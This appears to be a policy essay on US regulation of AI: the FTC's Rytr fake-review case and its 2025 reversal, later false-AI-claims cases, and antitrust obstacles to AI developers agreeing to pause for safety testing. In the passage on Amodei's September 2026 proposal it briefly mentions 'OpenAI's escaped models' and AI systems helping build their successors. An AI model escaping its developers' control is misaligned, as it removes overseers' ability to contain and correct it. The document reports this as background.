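Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 functions for producing text such as emails, blog posts and story plots. From April 2021, one of them, "Testimonial & Review", generated consumer reviews. The user chose a language and a tone, typed a few keywords and got up to three versions. A subscription cost $9 a month for limited text or $29 for unlimited text.

*In the Matter of Rytr LLC*, the FTC's complaint, includes examples of reviews in which the tool made up details. One user typed only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool produced a review by a happy dog owner whose pet smelled better, shed less and had a shinier coat. Another user typed a few words about a roofing company and an inspection, and got a review by someone who claimed to be a roofer and to have used the company for over two years. The FTC argued that because the users had supplied none of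 these details, the reviews would almost certainly be false if they posted them.

Rytr's records showed that 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, and that 24 had generated more than 10,000. One subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of particular packing and moving services. Another generated more than 39,200 in a single month for "replica" designer handbags and watches. A subscriber who had signed up with a business email address generated thousands of reviews for a business of the same name.

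The FTC's first charge was that Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities of deception. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about Winsted Hosiery, a company that falsely labeled its clothing as wool. Winsted argued that it had deceived nobody, because the shops it supplied knew the labels were false. The Court held it responsible anyway, for giving the shops the means to defraud their customers. The FTC later used the theory against makers of punch boards, which shops used to run illegal lotteries, and against organizers of pyramid schemes who wrote false sales pitches for their recruits to repeat.

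The second charge was unfairness. The FTC argued that many fake reviews would lead shoppers to waste money and would take sales from honest businesses, and that shoppers could not avoid the harm because the reviews looked real. It saw no benefits to weigh against this harm because it thought the tool had little or no legitimate use.

### Why the case divided the commission

The two Republican commissioners voted no. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, pointed out that the FTC did not accuse Rytr of making any false statement. He argued that the tool was unlike a punch board because a customer could use it to draft an honest review. If a possible illegal use were enough to make selling a tool unlawful, he wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too. He cited the Supreme Court's 1984 decision that Sony could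 sell video recorders, even though people could use them to infringe copyright, because the machines also had substantial lawful uses.

Ferguson accepted that the supplier of such a product can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. He noted that the FTC had proposed the same standard earlier in 2024, in a rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. The rule's first draft had no such requirement, and commenters had objected that it would make innocent suppliers liable.

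Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, focused on the unfairness charge. The FTC did not allege that anyone had posted any of the reviews. It assumed that users would copy the drafts unchanged, which she found implausible because Rytr gave them several versions to compare. She thought that even a draft with mistakes could help users write accurate reviews. For example, a mistaken line about shedding might remind a dog owner that the shampoo had made the shedding worse, and the owner could then say so in the review. She also noted that Rytr sold no plan for reviews alone. Unlimited text came with all 43 functions, so it was weak evidence that Rytr intended people to mass-produce reviews.

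The comparison with pencils is poor because Rytr sold a function specifically for reviews, and that function invented the customer's experience as well as the wording. Holyoak's example of the dog owner is believable, but it does not account for 83,000 reviews of moving services. Still, the FTC did not say how many people used the review function, so its figures do not show whether the heavy users were typical. The FTC did not strictly need to prove that any review was posted, because the legal test for unfairness covers injury that is only likely. But it had the text of some reviews and could have searched for them online. If subscribers were posting thousands of them, finding a few would have made the case much stronger.

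The dissents left room for some cases of this kind. Ferguson wrote that he might have agreed with the complaint if the tool really had no legitimate use. His own standard might also have covered Rytr if the company had seen in its records that a business was generating thousands of reviews of itself, but the FTC did not allege that it had.

Both dissenters worried about the effect on a young industry. Ferguson thought the FTC should hold back because so little was known about what AI would become. He also objected on free speech grounds, arguing that the same theory would let the agency ban Microsoft Word because someone might write a fake review with it. Holyoak was concerned that companies study FTC settlements and change their behavior to avoid similar charges, even when a court would probably have rejected the theory.

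The commissioners agreed that fake reviews should be banned but disagreed about who is responsible for them. A month earlier they had voted 5–0 for a rule that bans such reviews, including those written by AI, as Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* noted. DoNotPay and the store sellers had allegedly misled their own customers. Rytr's customers, however, got the text they asked for, and any deception would have come later, when one of them posted it. The law firm Kelley Drye made a similar point in *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness*, arguing that the novelty was direct liability for a third party's potential misuse and had little to do with AI.

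### The settlement and the majority's answer

Rytr settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and paid nothing. The FTC's *Decision and Order* barred it for 20 years from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or promoted for that purpose. Rytr had withdrawn the review function before the FTC announced the case, and it could keep selling the rest of its writing assistant.

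Eight commenters wrote to the FTC about the proposed Rytr order. Truth in Advertising's *TINA Comment to FTC re Rytr proposed order* (2024) supported it and stressed that the tool needed only a product name to write a detailed review. The Consumer Federation of America and two other groups wanted Rytr to block requests that were clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk. CAIDP, which had filed the 2023 complaint about GPT-4, asked for impact assessments and records of training data. SIIA, the trade group TechNet and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz urged the FTC to drop the case.

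The majority finalized the order without changes on December 16, 2024. In letters to commenters, the FTC (2024) told CAIDP that its requests went beyond the scope of the case. It told critics it had not concluded that every company offering to generate reviews breaks the law. Its case depended on the combination of unlimited output, minimal input and subscribers who had generated thousands of reviews.

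That answers the comparison with pencils and word processors better than anything in the complaint does. But the majority did not explain in the letters why it had no example of a posted review, or what Rytr knew about its subscribers.

### The AI Action Plan and the reversal

On January 23, 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a plan to secure American dominance in AI. The White House published the plan, America's AI Action Plan, that July. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, quotes the plan's instruction to the FTC in full. The agency was to review every investigation begun under President Biden and make sure that none relied on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It was also to review its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, seek to change or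 set aside any that imposed such a burden.

The instruction does not define an undue burden. It covered more than a dozen orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTC's AI Enforcement Review Gives Companies Chance at Reprieve* (2025). In a survey of the FTC's approach to AI a year later, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still singled out the instruction as critical for enforcement.

The FTC set aside the Rytr order on December 22, 2025, with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* called this the agency's first action under the plan. By then the commission had only two members, Republicans Ferguson and Mark Meador, and both voted to set the order aside.

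The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the two dissents. The Commission recognized at least three situations in which a company can be liable for supplying the means to deceive: it provides deceptive marketing material, it provides something inherently deceptive, or it has reason to know that the customer will use its product to break the law. The Commission found that the complaint fit none of them. On unfairness, it found that the complaint did not adequately allege likely injury or support the claim that the tool lacked benefits. It reasoned that an order that corrects no violation does nothing for consumers and therefore unduly burdens innovation.

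They were right that the FTC had not linked Rytr's records to any knowledge of deception. They also wrote that the complaint acknowledged a legitimate use for the tool, writing a first draft for the user to edit, but the paragraph they cited says only that it produced detailed, genuine-sounding reviews quickly and with little effort. A later paragraph denies that the tool had any real legitimate use. They found that the order was a burden, but named no company it had deterred and no product that Rytr had wanted to build and could not. Ferguson had criticized the 2024 majority for a similar omission, failing to give a single example of harm.

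No court ruled on the case in 2024 or 2025, so a later commission could try the theory again with better evidence. For now, according to Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026), the agency is shifting its focus from tools that can write fake reviews to the people who publish them. The firm notes that the FTC also sent companies a letter about complying with the 2024 rule on reviews. Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's head of consumer protection, said the agency was targeting "fraud and tangible consumer harm".

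### Later cases over false AI claims

The FTC under Ferguson continued to sue companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. In March 2025 it sued Click Profit, which claimed that an "AI supercomputer" powered its online stores. The FTC said most customers earned little or nothing after spending tens of thousands of dollars, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Shuts Down AI-Driven Business Opportunity Scheme*. Frankfurt Kurnit described a series of similar cases, including one against Ecom Genie, which had allegedly promised six-figure monthly incomes from AI tools. The FTC's proposed settlement with Click Profit's operators would ban them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about the use of AI.

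Like the DoNotPay case, other cases were about how well a product worked. In the last weeks of Khan's term, the FTC finalized an order against IntelliVision over deceptive claims about its facial recognition software. In April 2025, under Ferguson, the agency alleged that Workado had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when testing put it at 53 percent on general-purpose text. The order against Workado, finalized that August, lets the company keep selling the detector but requires reliable evidence for any accuracy figure it advertises.

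## The argument over competition policy as AI governance

Khan and Ferguson largely agreed about false advertising, but Khan's approach to competition was more contested. She believed AI would serve the public better if no small group of companies controlled it, and that the government should enforce antitrust law early to prevent that. Some critics thought she would hold back a young industry. Others feared more competition would make AI more dangerous, and in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the government to let rivals coordinate on slowing down.

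### Khan's case

In May 2023 Khan published an essay titled *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How* in The New York Times. She compared AI with the internet platforms of the mid-2000s, which regulators had mostly left alone while a few companies came to dominate them. A handful of firms already controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that AI developers needed, so she thought AI could strengthen their hold.

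Khan's argument starts with the layers of the AI industry. Chipmakers supply cloud providers, which rent computing power to AI developers, whose models other companies use in their applications. As she told the economist Paul Krugman in *Lina Khan on AI and More* (2026), one layer can quickly become a monopoly, and the monopolist can then distort the layers around it. For example, cloud providers might favor their own partners when chips are scarce. Khan therefore wanted the FTC to use existing laws to look for such gatekeepers before the markets settled.

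In her February 2025 essay *Stop Worshiping the American Tech Giants*, Khan took the release of a cheap and capable model by the Chinese company DeepSeek as a warning against government protection of the largest American firms as "national champions". She argued that companies that both build models and rent out computing power have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when models are inefficient. That conflict is weaker when chips are scarce, since a cloud provider with an efficient model can serve more customers with the same machines.

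Khan also argued that monopolies mostly improve existing products, while breakthroughs come from outsiders. The history of AI only partly supports her. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but OpenAI turned it into a hugely popular chatbot. Google's profits paid for the research, and a startup had more reason to take a risk on the result. Khan supported open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for the same reason. A startup can build on one without a gatekeeper's permission.

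In 2026 she said more about safety, telling ABC News that self-regulation by large technology companies was a "proven failure" and accusing Meta of having concealed evidence that its products harmed children. That week she had published another essay, arguing that the government could rein in the large AI companies by enforcing existing laws. She discussed it on NPR in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). These laws included product liability, consumer protection, public nuisance and tort law (which lets injured people sue for damages), all of which apply regardless of how many companies are in the market.

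### Rules for companies that control a layer

The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman proposed a fuller program in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. One of its tools, structural separation, would bar a company that controls one layer of the AI supply chain from owning businesses in another. A non-discrimination duty would let the company stay in both but require it to serve all its customers on fair terms. The government could also provide some AI infrastructure itself, such as a public cloud for researchers.

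Separation removes the reason to favor an affiliate, but it would also prevent useful combinations, such as Google designing chips for its own models. Applied strictly to ownership stakes, it would have ruled out the partnerships FTC staff studied. A non-discrimination duty would preserve more of these benefits, but it needs a regulator able to tell whether a slow response or high price is technically necessary or meant to hurt a rival. Public provision gives customers an alternative, but the government would have to keep buying expensive chips to keep it useful.

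In the Brookings Institution commentary *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) applied the second idea to companies that sell access to models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply thousands of application developers and compete with many of them. In mid-2025, Anthropic cut off the coding startup Windsurf's access to its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy the startup. An Anthropic cofounder said it would be "odd" to sell Claude to a company joining a rival. Ramzanali and Wheeler would forbid providers from cutting off customers in this way, unjustly discriminating in price, speed or quality, or using customers' data to copy their products.

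The Windsurf case shows a weakness in Khan's reliance on existing law. American courts rarely make a company sell to a rival, so Windsurf would probably have lost an antitrust suit. Ramzanali and Wheeler therefore want Congress and state legislatures to pass new rules. Those rules would need an exception for safety, because a developer must be able to cut off a customer that uses its model for hacking. Someone would have to judge whether a developer that cited safety was really trying to hurt a competitor.

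### The case for waiting

The economic objection is that regulators are trying to fix a market that works. In *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, Barnett (2026) complained that authorities in the US, the EU and the UK had opened investigations and considered preemptive action before they could identify any significant harm to competition. He pointed to rapid growth and thousands of new startups. The partnerships also support his argument, since they gave two newcomers, OpenAI and Anthropic, the money and computing power to challenge Google. A rule against such deals could have left Google with fewer serious rivals.

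Ferguson has shared some of this caution. White & Case's *Eyes on AI* quotes him saying the country should give the industry "the space to realize its full potential". According to Broadband Breakfast, he said the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, which he considered a good sign for competition. But he said he did not want companies to buy their way to a monopoly anywhere in the AI supply chain, which is close to Khan's concern about gatekeepers.

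It may well be getting cheaper to match last year's best model even as the cost of building next year's rises. Anthropic's growing commitments to its cloud providers suggest that developing leading models is not getting cheaper. Many new startups build applications on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so the number of startups is a poor measure of competition among model developers.

Khan replies that waiting is also risky. If one company comes to dominate a market, a later lawsuit may take years, and there may be no rivals left to restore. The FTC let Facebook buy Instagram in 2012, sued in 2020 to undo the purchase and lost at trial in November 2025. The judge assessed the market as it was by then, with TikTok and YouTube competing for the same users. Khan's supporters think the case shows how hard it is to act late, but Barnett's side could answer that TikTok entered the market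 without help from the FTC.

An inquiry also burdens companies much less than a prohibition does. The 6(b) orders caused five companies some expense and blocked no deal. Barnett's objection is stronger against structural separation, which would forbid whole types of business before anyone knew which of them did harm.

### Whether competition makes AI less safe

Another objection is that competition does speed up innovation, and that the speed is the problem. A developer that spends an extra three months testing a model may lose customers to one that does not. Each company might prefer that they all test for longer, but none wants to do so alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" could worsen the risks of AI.

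Khan's best counterexample is Boeing. In 1997 the US government let it buy McDonnell Douglas, its last American rival in large passenger jets, and Khan told Krugman that the lack of competition probably contributed to Boeing's later safety failures. But Boeing still had a strong European competitor, Airbus. A House committee found in 2020 that Boeing had developed the 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people, under heavy pressure to catch up with a new Airbus plane, as the racing objection would predict.

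A hypothetical example separates the effect of rivals from the effect of harm to outsiders. Suppose that three months of testing would reduce the expected damage from accidents by $3 billion, and that the developer would bear a tenth of that damage while people who never bought its product would bear the rest. The testing is then worth $300 million to the developer. If rivals would take $1 billion of its business during those months, it releases the model immediately. A monopolist would lose less from the delay because its customers have nowhere else to go, but it would also release the model immediately if the delay cost it $400 million.

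Fewer rivals would have helped if waiting had cost the monopolist less than $300 million. If courts held the developer liable for half the damage, the testing would be worth $1.5 billion to it, and it would wait with or without rivals. Khan's 2026 argument about liability therefore answers the racing objection better than her argument about monopoly does.

Liability also has limits. A victim has to trace the harm to a particular model and, in a negligence case, show that the developer took too little care. No company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is least effective at deterring the most damaging accidents. Governments usually set safety rules in advance for such risks.

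Competition policy can deal with exclusive contracts, high switching costs, the exclusion of rivals and the concentration of economic power in a few companies. These problems can also affect safety, since a government will struggle to discipline its only supplier. But the number of developers in the market does not change the loss a hospital suffers when an AI agent breaks into its computers. Open-weight models make the conflict between competition and safety especially clear, because they weaken gatekeepers but their developers cannot recall them after finding a dangerous flaw.

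### An agreement to wait three months

Antitrust law may even prevent developers from solving the problem together. If two leading AI developers agreed to delay their next models by three months for safety testing, they could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main federal law against collusion, which prohibits agreements that restrain trade. The FTC could challenge the same conduct under Section 5 of the FTC Act, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

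A court would ask whether the developers had made an agreement, and the signed document proves that they had. If each developer had decided independently to wait, even after reading about the other's delay, Section 1 would not apply.

The court would then decide how closely to examine the agreement. Courts condemn some kinds of agreement automatically, or "per se", without considering the reasons for them. These include agreements to fix prices or limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a promise not to sell a product for three months looks like a limit on output. If the court saw it that way, the developers would lose without the court considering what the tests had found.

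The developers would ask for the more lenient "rule of reason", under which a court weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They could cite *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied this rule to limits on televised college football because a sports league cannot exist without some agreement between rivals. The comparison is weak because each developer can build and sell a model without the other's help.

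The case would be difficult even under the rule of reason. Customers would argue that they had to wait three months for a better model. The size of that harm would depend on the developers' market share and whether another company released an equally good model. The developers could answer that testing produced a more reliable product. The customers would point out that each company could have tested its model without promising anything about the release date.

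The developers' real reason is that neither dares to test for long while the other is selling. This resembles an argument the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding among its members, claiming that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the Sherman Act does not let companies defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Felstead suggests that judges might be more sympathetic where the risk is catastrophic and falls on outsiders, but a company's lawyers could not rely on that.

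The possible damages are large even if each customer loses little. If a court valued a three-month delay at $2 a month for each of ten million subscribers, the losses would total $60 million, and the developers would owe $180 million because antitrust damages are tripled. A federal law on joint research gives companies some protection when they test products together, but it does not cover agreements that restrict how they sell those products.

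Felstead describes several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The legal risk is low if each developer decides for itself, higher if each has a contract with a shared auditor, and highest if the developers make a formal agreement. The features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, monitoring and penalties for cheating, are also the best evidence of an illegal agreement.

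### The request for an exemption

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he cited OpenAI's escaped models as a warning. His plan had three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic committed to doing this on its own. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states.

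The second step raised the antitrust problem. Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind welcomed his proposals that day. But Altman wrote that the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law to begin the work.

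A waiver for conversations would let companies compare test results and discuss which capabilities are too dangerous to release, but it would not necessarily protect an agreement to slow down, which Amodei's plan requires. AI companies seem to have asked officials for more than this. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

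Ferguson responded within days. He stressed that he was giving a personal opinion and said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). Khan had taken a similar position as chair, saying in April 2024 that AI companies had no exemption from the laws against collusion and price fixing, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Not 'Dazzled' by AI Companies' Attempts to Avoid Scrutiny*.

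Ferguson's suspicion of a regulatory "moat" is most persuasive when applied to both requests together. An exemption alone might help smaller companies catch up while the leaders slowed down. Regulation alone might burden small companies more, but the leaders would still have to compete with each other. With both, the leaders could compete less while compliance costs kept newcomers out. Amodei gave critics some reason for concern when he wrote that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that racing was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

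A company can gain from a rule and still be right that the public needs it, so the terms of the exemption are better evidence than the motives of those who ask for it. An exemption that covered prices or let companies divide up customers would deserve Ferguson's suspicion. One limited to specified tests, with officials present and a fixed end date, would give companies much less room to collude.

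The Justice Department had addressed the subject only in general terms before Amodei's request. In April 2026 Omeed Assefi, the acting head of its antitrust division, said he wanted the US to be a "giant" in AI but did not want companies to break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He did not say how those rules apply to safety agreements. In Congress, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption.

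Four subscribers to AI services sued on September 18, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google had already illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. Huamani reports that they relied on the executives' public replies to Amodei and on a July statement by senior employees of several leading developers. Praise for a proposal is weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the proposal involves seeking the government's permission first. The suit still illustrates the companies' problem, because defending even a weak antitrust case can be expensive.

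On September 29 the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. It called for internal controls, an independent auditor and a board committee to review the results, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). These measures carry little antitrust risk because each company can adopt them without promising its rivals anything about release dates, but they also leave each company free to release a model as soon as it likes.

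### Guidance, an exemption or a law

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presented the views of unnamed antitrust experts, most of whom opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but saw value in official guidance. One expert warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Companies can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether it intends to challenge a planned agreement, or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law left more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested.

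The two agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, near the end of Khan's term. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies sought public comment on possible replacements. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, urged the agencies to presume that genuine joint ventures in AI research and testing help competition.

New guidelines would make it easier for developers to share tests and report dangerous flaws to each other. They would give less protection to the agreement to wait three months, because the agencies' promises do not bind private plaintiffs, state attorneys general or the courts. Only Congress could fully protect such an agreement. It has allowed similar coordination before. During the Covid pandemic, the Defense Production Act gave competing medical suppliers a defense against antitrust suits when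 they coordinated under federal supervision.

Even a well-designed exemption would allow companies to cooperate without requiring them to. A developer could refuse to join, or join and leave once its rivals had stopped. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a "ruse" and proposed a structure that safety talks could use until Washington provided real leadership.

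A law that required every leading developer to test its models, and to stop if they proved too dangerous, would solve more of the problem. Felstead points out that companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring. They may also lobby for it together, since the Supreme Court has long protected joint efforts to persuade the government. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI systems improve themselves, and pace development more generally.

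Such a law would cover developers that refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, but not those that operate only abroad. It could also shield large companies from competition, as Ferguson fears, if small companies had to meet the same requirements as Anthropic or Google. Congress could reduce that risk by applying the law only to the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train.
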